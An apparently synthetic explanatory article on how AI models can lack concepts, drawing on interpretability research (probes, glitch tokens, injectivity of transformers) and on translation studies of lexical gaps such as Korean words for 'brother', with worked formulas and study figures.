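# How AI systems handle concepts missing from their learned ontology

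## What does it mean for a model to lack a concept?

A trained AI model represents the world in terms of a limited set of things, properties and distinctions. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what people intend, call this set the model's ontology. The people who train and instruct the model have their own ontology, which may not match the model's. A model lacks a concept when someone's word, question or goal depends on a distinction that the model's ontology does not contain, or contains in a form the model cannot use.

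An article on the forum LessWrong, *ontology identification*, describes a system whose model of the world contains atoms but nothing smaller. The system represents each carbon atom as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms it has bonded to. Suppose a chemist asks whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier because each nucleus has two extra neutrons. *Diamond maximizer*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines carbon as "any nucleus containing six protons and any number of neutrons", which includes carbon-14. The system can't state or apply that definition because it has no concept of nuclei, protons or neutrons. It may well still answer "yes", and be right, because it represents everything that bonds like carbon as type 6.

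An agent can have more than one ontology. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* lists some that a system might use: atoms and the void, classical physics, quantum mechanics, or the tables, chairs and people of everyday life. People switch among these, and the essay suggests that a machine need not keep to one either.

### The basic terms

Alignment writers mostly use "concept" to mean a distinction that a mind or model can draw and use across many situations, with or without a word for it. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) add the practical condition that someone who has the concept can teach it to others, who can then use it to do something new. For example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that knowledge to identify birds.

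Language models read and write text in tokens, pieces of text from a fixed list. A common word is often one token, and a rare word usually takes several. Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns in training and uses in place of the token. Whole words and sentences can have embeddings too. The model computes further patterns of numbers from the embeddings, layer by layer. A representation is a pattern that encodes something about the input. The same token leads to different patterns in different sentences. The model's internal state is the full pattern at one point in the computation.

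A latent variable is a quantity that we don't observe directly but that explains what we do observe. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) give a clear example in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* A drawing program turns an object's three-dimensional position into a picture. An image model receives the picture, and the position is the latent variable that explains it. For the chemist, the latent variable is the number of neutrons, which explains the weight on the scale.

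### Four kinds of absence

Sometimes only the word is missing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) mentions the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and coziness in company, and the Korean *jeong*, an affection that grows only with time and shared experience. English has no single word for either, yet an English speaker can get a fair idea of both from a sentence or two. Similarly, a system that knew about neutrons but had no label "carbon-14" could use "carbon with two extra neutrons" instead. Such descriptions are longer and somewhat less precise than a single word, but translators have long had ways of handling this problem.

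Conversely, a model can have a token for a word without having learned its meaning. Developers normally fix a language model's token list before training, so some tokens may appear rarely or never in the training text. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) traces "glitch tokens" to this cause. These tokens occur too rarely to acquire a stable embedding, and the model behaves erratically when they appear in its input. Rumbelow and Watkins, who documented the effect in 2023, found tokens that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not repeat correctly.

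A third possibility is that the model's representation erases the distinction. Human colour vision routinely does this. *MAME* (2025) recounts that physically different mixtures of light can look identical to people, and that experiments on such mixtures showed that people do not sense wavelength directly. Similarly, the atom-only system records both carbon-12 and carbon-14 as type 6.

A model may also represent a concept without linking it to the right word or to what the model does. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) found this in CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. CLIP's image embeddings contain information about which colour belongs to which object, but that information is lost in the link to language. CLIP does badly at choosing between captions that differ in these pairings. Yet simple classifiers using its image embeddings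 could tell whether a scene contained an object with an odd pairing of colour and shape, with accuracy above 0.80 in scenes of up to 35 objects.

These four call for different repairs. A longer description fixes a missing word and does nothing for an erased distinction.

### When two inputs leave the same state

The erased distinction has an exact form. Write f for the computation that takes an input x to an internal state f(x), and write g for anything that works from that state alone, whether the later layers of the network, a module that answers questions, or a researcher's measuring tool. Suppose that two different inputs x and x′ produce the same state:

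f(x) = f(x′)

If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)) for every function g, because a function gives only one output for each input. Training g further or asking a better question therefore can't distinguish x from x′. That requires changing f or giving g another source of information.

In the carbon case, let x be a diamond of ordinary carbon and x′ the same diamond with one carbon-14 atom in it. Both leave the same record, type-6 objects each bonded to four others, so a system that works from the record cannot tell which diamond contains the carbon-14 atom. The system gives the same answer for both when asked "is this carbon?", and that answer happens to be right. It also gives the same answer for both when asked "does this contain carbon-14?", so it is wrong about one of them. If it guessed at random instead, it would still be right only half the time on average over an equal mix of the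 two diamonds.

The argument no longer applies if the system has a sufficiently fine scale and its state includes weight. The two states would then differ, and a programmer could train g to report "heavy carbon", even though the system's ontology would still not include neutrons. So although equal states prove that a distinction is gone, a difference between states proves very little about which concepts the system has.

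Text models almost never erase anything in this strict sense. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard transformer language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, different prompts lead to different final states with probability one over the random starting parameter values, and that ordinary training preserves this. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two prompts with the same state. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the states at one layer. However, two tokens with identical embeddings would collide, and prompts may collide in a model that stores its numbers at low precision. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit states, and a modest number with 4-bit states.

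That narrows the argument without emptying it, because states can be nearly equal. If g's output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the state, then

|g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))| ≤ L · ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

and a tiny gap between states needs a very steep g, which will also overreact to small differences of no importance. *TIDE* (2026) measured persistently small gaps between certain pairs of tokens, numerals above all, through nearly the whole depth of a small Llama model, and derived a similar limit: no later feed-forward layer, however wide, can pull such a pair apart without destabilising other inputs. With long inputs, *Transformers need glasses!* (2024) showed that the final states of two different sequences can draw together until the computer's arithmetic cannot separate them.

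The theorem also applies only to the text that reaches the model. The prompts "carbon-12" and "carbon-14" are different strings and produce different states. But if a person types "a lump of carbon" about two different lumps, or a camera takes the same picture of both, the network receives the same input for each. For questions about the world, f must therefore take the world as its input and include the sensors and the description.

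### Testing for each kind

One way to test whether a model lacks only the word for a concept is to describe the concept in a phrase and ask the model to sort new cases with it. If the model correctly sorts cases that the description did not mention, that is good evidence that it already had the concept, or could at least assemble it from parts it had.

If a model hasn't learned a token, it may fail to repeat it, and the token's embedding may look like one that training never touched. *MUTANT* (2025) describes a way to check the embedding: add dummy tokens that never occur in the training data, average their embeddings after training, and list the real tokens closest to that average. The listed tokens are only candidates until they are confirmed by testing the model's behaviour, for example by asking it to repeat them.

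To find distinctions that a model has erased, a tester can look for pairs of different inputs that the model represents as similar. One benchmark, used in *un²CLIP* (2025), collects pairs of images that are close together in CLIP's representation but far apart in that of another image model, DINOv2. It has fifteen pairs for each of nine kinds of detail, including orientation, quantity and viewpoint. A tester can also construct inputs that the model represents as similar. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which Feather and colleagues built artificial inputs to match a network's internal activity on a real image or sound. When they matched the deeper layers, the images looked like noise to people, who did little better than chance at naming them. The network had discarded distinctions that people rely on, and it had probably kept some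 that people do not notice.

To detect a concept that a model represents but does not use, researchers need to train a probe, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's hidden representation. They also need to change that representation and see whether the output changes. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, did both using pairs of images, such as a normal ostrich and one edited to have three legs. When asked for a count, the smallest of their three models was right on 138 of 197 normal images but only 6 of the edited ones. Yet in about half of the cases where it gave the familiar number, a probe at some middle layer put most of its probability on the true one. The researchers then copied representations from the edited-image run into the normal run, one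 layer at a time. Copying at early layers hardly changed the answer, and the effect more than tripled at layer 27, near the end, so the count was readable well before it had much influence on the answer.

The second step is needed because a probe can recover a value that has no effect on the model's output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a toy network that takes three numbers i, j and k. Its three hidden units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k, and their output weights are 0, 1 and 0. A probe on the first unit recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that unit with any other value would leave the output unchanged.

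Researchers who cannot inspect a model's internals have to judge from its behaviour whether it lacks a concept or has it but fails to use it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, made this distinction for facts rather than concepts. They gave a model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the key name or date. If the model could supply it, they counted the fact as stored, and then asked about it in other wordings and in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without intermediate reasoning. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) gives a smaller hint, only the first token of the answer, and compares its effect with that of equally likely wrong first tokens. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a model ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate but failed to produce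 it in 1,000 attempts.

### Why a failed search does not prove absence

If a probe for neutron number does no better than guessing, the model may still have the concept but represent it in different terms. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes the best-known example, a model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99 percent. The model tracked the board very well, but it represented stones by whether they belonged to the player to move rather than by color. A researcher who had tried only the first probes would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't track the board well.

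A linear probe can also miss a concept because of the shape of its representation. The probe looks for a straight direction in the state, but Lee and colleagues list concepts that lie on circles or spirals, such as days of the week. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how much more a small nonlinear network can extract than the model's own output step makes readable, and treats a large difference as a sign that the information is present in another form. The case for absence is stronger when linear and nonlinear probes both fail, as *PoolBench* (2026) found for its hardest concepts in three models, but it still depends on the layer, the examples and the size of the probe. Tests that try to delete a concept are similarly limited, and *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) notes that a failure may lie in the deletion method and not in the representation.

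A weak probe can miss a concept that a model has, but a more powerful probe may find one that the model lacks. If the state of a text model identifies the whole prompt, a powerful enough probe could reconstruct the prompt and work out the concept by itself. Even a simple probe can succeed on an untrained network. In a simulation by Kutluozen and colleagues, a linear probe recovered the latent variables almost perfectly from a random network of about 100 units. Trained and random networks differed on the reverse measure, the share of a network's activity that the latent variables explained. This was about 0.99 in a wide network with the right training pressure and about 0.2 in a random one. A probe may also learn something that merely accompanies the concept in the training examples. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses probes for truth that failed on negated sentences,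 which suggests that they had made this mistake.

Strictly, we can prove that a model lacks a concept only by finding two inputs that differ in that concept but produce the same internal state, and such pairs hardly ever occur in text models. Otherwise, lacking a concept is a matter of degree, and it is usually more useful to test the narrower claim that a model cannot use a given distinction for a given task.

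### Concepts on one side only

The concepts discussed so far are ones that a person has and the model lacks. In 2022, Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, drew a diagram that also includes the reverse case. It has two overlapping circles, H for what humans represent and M for what machines represent. H − M holds the concepts that only humans have, M − H those that only machines have, and H ∩ M those that they seem to share. Kim also gave a keynote that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Its abstract, *Beyond interpretability*, calls for an imperfect but useful language through which people could learn from AI.

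The carbon example can illustrate either H − M or M − H. If a chemist knows about neutrons and the system does not, the concept of neutrons lies in H − M. In the LessWrong article, however, the programmers know only atomic physics and the machine goes on to discover the nucleus, so the concept lies in M − H.

The best evidence for M − H in real systems comes from chess. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game without human examples, and kept those that contained information absent from human games. They then showed example positions to four top grandmasters, who afterwards got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in similar positions. This suggests that humans can learn a concept that starts in M − H, though four players is a small sample. The researchers also searched only for linear representations, so they may have missed concepts represented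 in other ways. Other concepts have remained in M − H. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016, and say that nobody yet understands the general idea behind it.

The overlap is the least certain region. Hewitt and colleagues expect that even concepts that look shared will turn out to differ. They assume this rather than measure it, but their example gives reason for caution. In 2017, OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network, known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was favourable or unfavourable. The match was reasonably good on one test set, but that does not establish how the unit behaves on other text. Similarly, two systems could both have something their makers label "carbon", with one sorting atoms by their bonds and the other by their weight. They would agree with each other and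 with a chemist on ordinary samples, but the second system would disagree with the first and with the chemist on carbon-14, which weighs almost exactly as much as ordinary nitrogen.

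## What do translators do when a language has no word?

Translators often meet a word that has no counterpart in the language they are translating into. They can nearly always find a substitute, because people can grasp a concept without having a word for it. But each substitute loses part of the meaning, and some add facts that weren't in the original. Readers can rarely tell that anything was lost or added.

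### What languages can express and what they must

In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that every language can convey all "cognitive experience", roughly the factual content of what people say. Speakers who lack a word can borrow one, translate a foreign one part by part, coin one, extend the meaning of an existing one, or use a longer description. When the Chukchi of northeast Siberia began to write their language, they called a screw a "rotating nail", steel "hard iron" and chalk "writing soap". Speakers of Koryak called an aeroplane a "flying steamship". Although aeroplanes don't run on steam, the phrase misled nobody because it meant the flying equivalent of a steamship.

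A description works only for someone who understands the concepts it uses. In Jakobson's example, a person from a culture without cheese can understand the English word on learning that it means food made of pressed curds, as long as they know what "curds" means. A description of carbon-14 doesn't work for the atom-only system because the system has no concept of neutrons.

In Jakobson's view, languages differ in what they require speakers to express. To translate "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the speaker completed the hiring and whether the worker was a man or a woman, because the Russian verb and noun have different forms for each. But the Russian version doesn't distinguish "hired" from "have hired", or "a worker" from "the worker". An isolated sentence translated back and forth between the two languages could lose all its original content. Jakobson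 cites the Geneva linguist Karcevski, who compared this to repeatedly changing money at bad rates. A richer context reduces the loss.

Translation is harder when the target language makes a distinction that the source language lacks than when the reverse is true, because the translator needs a fact that the source text may not give. Old Russian had a special form for exactly two brothers, and an English translator can simply add a word and write "two brothers". But someone translating "She has brothers" into a language with separate forms for two and for more than two must either pick one or write, awkwardly, "She has either two or more than two brothers".

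Jakobson made an exception for poetry, which he thought nobody could translate in the strict sense. Boris Pasternak called a book of poems *My Sister Life*, which is natural in Russian because the noun for "life" is feminine. The Czech noun is masculine, and the title drove the poet Josef Hora to despair when he tried to translate the book.

### What counts as a lexical gap

Linguists call a missing word a lexical gap. Gaps depend on a comparison between languages, and Vladimir Ivir's *Lexical gaps* (1977) treated them as part of contrastive linguistics, the field that makes such comparisons. *The Cases of Non-Equivalence between English and Lithuanian* (Cvilikaitė, 2007) points out that a gap appears in only one of the two languages, so a translator working from English into Lithuanian finds gaps only in Lithuanian. According to *Translating lexical gaps* (Perisic, 2020), native speakers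 do not usually notice the gaps in their own language.

Researchers agree less about where a gap begins. Cvilikaitė does not count "zoo" as a gap in Lithuanian, because speakers use the two words of *zoologijos sodas* as a fixed unit. She does count "harvester", because speakers have to put together a free phrase meaning roughly "machine for gathering the crop". *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs* (Jung, Cohen and Bergen, 2026) requires a single word, which avoids the need to judge which phrases are conventional. Under that definition, "zoo" would also be a gap in Lithuanian.

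A second disagreement is about whether a gap requires a missing word or a missing concept. Alymova's (2022) doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Cross-cultural lacunarity and translation techniques*, follows the disagreement through several decades of research. The translators Vinay and Darbelnet recognised both cases in 1958. Russian has a single word for boiling or boiled water, *kipyatok*, and French does not. The linguist Gak called this a gap in French, because French speakers have the concept but no single word for it. Muraviev saw no gap, because French speakers have the concept and can say *eau bouillante*. He reserved the term for concepts that a community does not have.

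Savitsky sided with Gak and used an example from geometry. German has a word, *Kathete*, for either of the two sides that form the right angle of a triangle. He argued that English has a gap here because English speakers know Pythagoras's theorem and therefore have the concept. The Pirahã of the Amazon do not know Euclidean geometry, so in his view their language has no gap, and the German word simply falls outside their system. (English textbooks do in fact call these sides "legs", which is one of Jakobson's stretched words.)

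The linguist J. C. Catford drew a similar line in 1965. He called untranslatability linguistic when it comes from differences between the two languages, and cultural when the target culture lacks the thing or practice itself. Chesterman notes in *Catford revisited* that Catford thought of meaning as bound to a particular language and defined translation as replacing one text with another rather than transferring a meaning. On that view, translation does not fully preserve the meaning of even ordinary words.

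Gaps also close over time. Several generations of linguists cited the Russian *imeninnik*, a man celebrating the feast of his patron saint, as a word with no English equivalent. Alymova shows that Russians now mostly use it for someone celebrating a birthday, so it can be translated as "birthday boy". Another common example, *sutki*, means a period of twenty-four hours but can usually be translated as "day". That translation fails only where the difference matters, for example in a rule that a doctor must see a prisoner at least once in every twenty-four hours.

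### Eleven ways to lack an equivalent

Mona Baker's textbook for translators, *In Other Words* (2011), lists eleven common ways in which a language can lack an equivalent for a foreign word. The target culture may not know the thing, as most do not know the English airing cupboard. Or people may know the concept but have no word for it. Many languages have no word for "savoury", or for "landslide" in the sense of an overwhelming majority. A single word may also take a long sentence to explain. The Brazilian *arruação* means clearing the rubbish from under coffee trees and piling it in the middle of the row to make it easier to recover beans dropped during the harvest.

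Sometimes the two languages divide the same range of meaning differently. Indonesian uses *kehujanan* for going out in the rain without knowing that it is raining and *hujan-hujanan* for doing so knowingly. Russian has expressions for several kinds of facilities but no ready word for facilities in general. In British Sign Language, a sign for "hit" normally shows how and where the blow landed. More often, a language has the general word but lacks specific ones, as when it has a word for "house" but none for "bungalow", "croft" or "chalet". Japanese has six verbs for "give", and the right one depends on who is giving to whom.

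The other types involve tone and form. The traditional Arabic expression for homosexuality literally means "sexual perversion", so it is hard to use in a neutral sentence, although a less judgemental word is becoming more common. Arabic also has no direct equivalent of the English ending "-able", so "drinkable" becomes "suitable for drinking". German and the Scandinavian languages have an equivalent of the English "-ing" form but use it much less, so a translation that copies every instance sounds stilted. The source text may also contain a loan word. "Dilettante" is a loan word in English, Russian and Japanese but not in Arabic, so an Arabic translator can convey its meaning but not its air of sophistication.

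Baker does not assign a remedy to each type, because the choice also depends on the context and purpose of the translation. She separates two parts of a word's meaning that the remedies treat very differently. Propositional meaning can make a statement true or false, while expressive meaning is the speaker's feeling or attitude. "Complain" and "whinge" differ mainly in expressive meaning.

### What each strategy keeps and loses

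One of the most common strategies is to use a more general word. Spanish and Arabic translators of a leaflet for a hair product turned "shampoo the hair" into "wash the hair", and the Spanish translator of Stephen Hawking's *A Brief History of Time* described the earth as revolving around the sun rather than orbiting it. This keeps the core meaning but loses detail, which the context may restore, as in the leaflet, where the next words name the shampoo. Readers can't see the loss, because "wash" is an ordinary word. A plain statement remains true, since anyone who shampoos their hair also washes it, but a prohibition may become too broad. If a sign that bans buses is translated with the word for vehicles, it also bans cars and bicycles.

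Translators can use a more neutral word, which preserves the facts but loses the attitude. In an English brochure, someone "mumbles" that the competitors do it. The nearest Italian verb, *mugugnare*, tends to suggest dissatisfaction rather than embarrassment or confusion, so the translator used "suggests" instead. A Chinese translator changed the panda's mountain "home" to its "habitat". Readers can't tell from either translation that the attitude was lost. Translators can sometimes restore the attitude by adding a word. The Italian *falansteri*, a term for communal dwellings, is pejorative, so an English translator wrote "ugly blocks of flats" and explained the added adjective in a footnote. Readers who skip the footnote will assume that "ugly" was in the original.

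In cultural substitution, the translator gives up the literal content to keep the effect. Hawking's book opens with a public lecture by a scientist, perhaps Bertrand Russell, after which an old lady tells him that the world rests on a tower of tortoises. In the Greek edition, Alice in Wonderland gives the lecture, and the Queen objects that the world is a playing card supported by other playing cards. The joke and its point survive, but Greek readers have no reason to suspect the change unless they know the original. The strategy is uncontroversial when the literal content doesn't matter, as when a translator renders the Italian insult *porca*, literally a sow, as "bitch".

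A loan word is the most visible choice. The German version of a British museum's leaflet mentions "Cream-Tea" experts, in inverted commas, and the reader can see at once that the thing is foreign. The word keeps the reference to a particular English custom, but readers who don't already know what a cream tea is learn nothing about it from the word alone. Translators can solve this by adding an explanation. An Arabic translator kept the English "cap" and added that it was a plastic hat which covers the hair. After one such explanation, the translator can use the word alone for the rest of the text. The French translator of the first Harry Potter book kept "prefect" as *préfet* and had Harry ask what it meant, so that another character could explain. Loan words may also change meaning once people adopt them. In Japanese, "feminist" usually describes a man who is excessively soft with women,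 so a reader who recognises the English word will misunderstand it.

Paraphrase is the most precise strategy for translating propositional meaning. When the target language has a related word in another form, the paraphrase can be short, as when "creamy" becomes "resembles cream" in Arabic. Otherwise the translator has to explain the concept, as when an Arabic translator turned "affidavit" into a written communication supported by an oath. That paraphrase is accurate and complete, but a new phrase has none of the associations that a word gathers through long use. In German, dining "alfresco" becomes sitting and eating on the terrace in the open, which describes the same activity but loses the touch of elegance. The reader may notice that the wording is laboured but cannot tell that it replaces a single word. Paraphrases are also often too long for subtitles, packaging and book titles.

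Translators sometimes omit a word or phrase, which leaves no trace in the translation. An English text on panda reserves says that the panda's home "gave us" many of the plants in European gardens. The Chinese translator left out "gave us", presumably because Chinese readers are not the "us". An Arabic translator of a carpet maker's press release dropped "already" from a sentence about the great interest in a new range, which removed the suggestion that the interest had come sooner than expected. Baker thinks that omission often does no harm, but she recommends it only as a last resort.

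An omission can also change a sentence's meaning. Cvilikaitė found an example in a Lithuanian translation of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In the original, Winston feels Julia's shoulders "give a wriggle of dissent", but in the Lithuanian version her shoulders shivered. The dictionary defines "dissent" only as disagreement or a difference of opinion, and neither fits easily after "wriggle". The translator kept the movement but left out the disagreement, so a Lithuanian reader could easily think Julia is cold or frightened.

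Baker's eighth strategy is to use a picture. Arabic has no short way of saying that a teabag is tagged, so a Lipton packet for the Arab market shows a tagged teabag. This works for physical objects but wouldn't work for an abstract concept like "privacy".

Other scholars classify the techniques differently. Ivir, in *Translation of Culture and Culture of Translation*, lists seven procedures, including creating a new word, and considers choosing the right one for a particular act of communication harder than listing them. Alymova found 26 techniques in Russian and Spanish subtitles for English-language films, many of them finer divisions of Baker's. For instance, she separates partial from complete omission, and distinguishes between adding, replacing and removing a metaphor.

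How often translators choose a visible strategy depends on the kind of text. Alymova cites a study by Nikolaeva (2005) of 400 cases in which a Russian literary work used a term with no French equivalent. The translators used an approximate equivalent, a familiar French expression with a somewhat different meaning, in 53 percent of cases. They paraphrased in 29 percent, transliterated the Russian word in 12 percent and mixed strategies in 6 percent. By contrast, Pedersen (2011) found that translators of Scandinavian subtitles most often kept the foreign term when they met a cultural reference. Keeping the term shows readers that something is foreign but leaves them to work out what it means.

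### "Brother" in Korean

Korean has no everyday word that covers all brothers. A man calls his older brother *hyeong*, and a woman calls hers *oppa*. A younger brother is *namdongsaeng* to both. To translate "My brother called" into Korean, a translator therefore needs to know whether the brother is older or younger than the speaker and, if he is older, whether the speaker is a man or a woman. In "Chris's brother called", the word for an older brother depends on Chris's sex, which the name doesn't indicate.

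The English sentence contains none of this. A simple calculation shows how much is missing. Assume that half of all brothers are older than the sibling who mentions them, and that half of the siblings are women. The three Korean words then have these probabilities:

*namdongsaeng* 1/2, *hyeong* 1/4, *oppa* 1/4

Information theory measures missing information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The amount missing here is

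½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ¼ · 2 = 1.5 bits

To translate "brother" into Korean, a translator always needs to ask whether he is older or younger than the speaker. Half the time he is older, and the translator also needs to ask the speaker's sex, because a man calls his older brother *hyeong* and a woman calls hers *oppa*. A younger brother is *namdongsaeng* for both. A translator who knows only that the speaker is a woman still lacks one bit of information, whether the brother is older. One who knows neither fact and can't ask does best by always writing *namdongsaeng*, which will be wrong half the time.

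Usually the translator can find the answer in the surrounding text. An earlier page may mention that the speaker remembers the day her brother was born, which settles both questions. When the context contains no clue, the translator has to invent the answer or avoid the question. Korean speakers can avoid it with *namja hyeongje*, which means "male sibling". This option exists because the constraint comes from vocabulary, whereas Jakobson's point about what speakers must express concerned grammar. The term works well on a form that asks how many brothers someone has, but it sounds odd from a person reporting a phone call, so a translator of dialogue will rarely want to use it.

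This case differs from most of Baker's examples because the translator risks adding false information rather than losing information. If the translator writes *oppa*, Korean readers will understand that the speaker is a woman with an older brother. They can't tell that the translator added this, since a Korean author would have used the same word. In a novel, readers may discover the mistake only when a later chapter gives the brother's age.

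A translator going from Korean to English has the opposite problem. "Older brother" preserves the age, but English speakers often say just "brother", and neither wording records the sex of the younger sibling. If a second translator then puts the English back into Korean without the original, *oppa* can become *hyeong*, which changes the younger sibling from a sister to a brother. Karcevski compared this kind of loss to a bad exchange rate.

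### Missing words in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation have known about this problem for decades. Viegas (1997) used the term "language gaps" for all cases where languages don't match one to one, including words whose meaning the target language lacks. Viegas judged that none of the approaches used in earlier systems had completely solved these gaps, and proposed combining a store of knowledge about the world with planning techniques.

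Jung and colleagues summarise three more recent studies. In one, Khishigsuren and colleagues (2022) tested machine translation from English into Russian, Korean, Japanese, Hungarian and Mongolian. The translations had significantly larger errors of meaning when the English sentence contained a kinship word with no direct equivalent in the target language, such as "brother".

Ebrahimi and von der Wense (2024) studied question answering, where a wrong word can lead to a wrong answer, using questions in Catalan, German, Farsi, Hindi and Vietnamese that involved English lexical gaps. Models did worse with machine translations of the questions into English than with reference translations, which the researchers could treat as correct. They also did worse when they answered directly in the original language. Both differences were larger for languages less similar to English.

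These two studies describe systems that newer models have since replaced, so their error rates are a poor guide to present performance. The problem with "brother", however, does not depend on the quality of the system, because no model can determine the brother's age from a sentence that does not contain it. A better system can use a longer context, ask the user, or choose a wording that leaves the age open. A system that receives one sentence at a time and must return one translation can only choose such a wording.

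Woojin Lee and colleagues (2025) tested conversation instead of translation. They gave multilingual models scenarios involving Korean emotion words that have no English equivalent and checked whether the replies were suitably empathetic. Models trained mainly on English struggled to respond appropriately. The model is given the Korean word and doesn't need to find an English one, so the difficulty comes from what it has learned about the word or how it uses that knowledge.

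### Finding gaps in a model's embeddings

If a word has no equivalent in another language, its embedding should have no very close neighbour among that language's words. Jung and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for finding lexical gaps. Existing methods rely on bilingual experts or an agreed hierarchy of concepts. Such a hierarchy exists for kinship, where everyone accepts that a maternal aunt is a kind of aunt. Psychologists have not agreed on one for emotions, so the researchers chose emotion words as a hard test.

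The researchers took adjectives from a hand-made Korean-English dataset that marks words with no single-word equivalent in the other language. The dataset supplied 209 Korean and 235 English adjectives with translations, and 19 Korean and 27 English adjectives without a single-word equivalent. The researchers placed each adjective in the sentence "I am X", or its Korean counterpart, and ran the sentence through language models trained only on these two languages. They kept the ten combinations of model and layer that best separated true translation pairs from mismatched ones.

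They used each of the ten in four versions. One was the unaltered embedding. Another kept only the 256 directions along which the embeddings varied most. A third rotated the embeddings of one language to bring known translation pairs as close together as possible, and the fourth combined the two changes. If the rows of X are the embeddings of the source words and the rows of Y those of their translations, the rotation is the matrix W that minimises

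‖XW − Y‖

among all matrices that leave lengths and angles unchanged. The researchers repeated everything with 100 random divisions of the ordinary words into a training set and a test set. Ten combinations, four versions and 100 divisions make 4,000 embedding spaces for each direction of translation.

In each space they found every word's nearest neighbour in the other language and measured the similarity. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, but some words lie close to a great many others and would look like good matches for everything. The researchers therefore used a corrected score:

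score(x, y) = 2 cos(x, y) − r(x) − r(y)

Here r(x) is the average cosine between x and its ten nearest neighbours in the other language, and r(y) is the same for y. A pair scores highly only if its two words are closer to each other than either is to its neighbours on average.

The gap words tended to have weaker matches than the ordinary words in 94 percent of the spaces for Korean and 97 percent for English. These percentages are less decisive than they sound, because a space counted even if a randomly chosen gap word was only slightly more likely than not to score below a randomly chosen ordinary word. The 4,000 spaces also share the same few models and the same 19 or 27 gap words, so they are far from 4,000 independent tests.

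As a stricter test, the researchers checked whether the scores could pick out individual gap words. They trained a simple classifier to estimate the probability that a word was a gap from its scores in the unrotated spaces, leaving out one word at a time and testing on it. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random gap word above a random ordinary one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The classifier reached 0.81 for Korean and 0.76 for English. With a cut-off at a probability of one half, it found 18 of the 19 Korean gap words and 26 of the 27 English ones. Adding the rotated spaces raised the Korean AUC only to 0.83, and the classifier then found fewer gap words in both languages. Evidently, training had already roughly aligned the two languages in the models.

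The classifier also flagged many ordinary words, and the published figures allow an estimate of how many. Let t be the share of gap words above the cut-off and f the share of ordinary words above it. With probability t(1 − f), a random gap word lies above the cut-off and a random ordinary word below it, and the ranking of that pair is correct. The AUC is therefore at least t(1 − f), which gives

f ≥ 1 − AUC / t

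About 50 of the 235 ordinary English words (a rate of about 0.21) were wrongly flagged, compared with 26 real gaps. For Korean, it was about 30 of 209 (about 0.15), compared with 18 real gaps. Most of the flagged words were therefore false alarms. That is tolerable because the method is meant to shorten the list that a bilingual expert has to check.

The classifier missed two words. One was the Korean *gigomanjanghada*, which can mean either being enraged or being in one's glory. Only one of these meanings lacks an English equivalent, and a bare "I am X" does not show which is intended. The other was "lovesick". The researchers suspect that their embeddings handle compounds badly, because when a word took more than one token, they averaged the embeddings of its pieces.

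Jung and colleagues tested only emotion words in Korean and English, and they say other domains and language pairs still need testing. Repeating the study exactly would also require models trained on just the two languages being compared. Most widely used models are trained on many more languages, and their embeddings may not separate gap words from ordinary ones in the same way.

The method also requires the model to have embeddings for the gap words, since finding that "lovesick" has no close Korean match means comparing its embedding with those of Korean words. A weak match indicates that no Korean word on the list is close to "lovesick", but the model may still have learned its meaning from English text. Having an embedding doesn't prove that the model has the concept either, because even a token that hardly occurred in training has one. A gap between two languages therefore doesn't establish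 a gap in the model, and a tester who wants to know whether the model lacks the concept has to examine how it uses the word.

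## What happens when a model has no token for a word?

Nearly all current language models break a word that isn't on their token list into smaller pieces that are, so they can read and write any word, including one that nobody has used before. But the pieces only give the spelling, which may or may not hint at the meaning. Models also get hardly any training on some of the tokens that are on the list.

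### The unknown-word symbol

In the mid-2010s, most neural translation systems worked from a fixed list of whole words. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, put the usual size at 30,000 to 50,000 words. The simplest systems replaced every word outside the list, called an out-of-vocabulary word, with the same "unknown" symbol.

Suppose neither "tritium" nor "radiocarbon" was on the list. "The sample contained tritium" and "The sample contained radiocarbon" would then both reach the network as "The sample contained" plus the unknown symbol. This is erasure in the strict sense, because both sentences produce the same internal state. The network could still infer from the other words that the sample contained some substance, but not which one.

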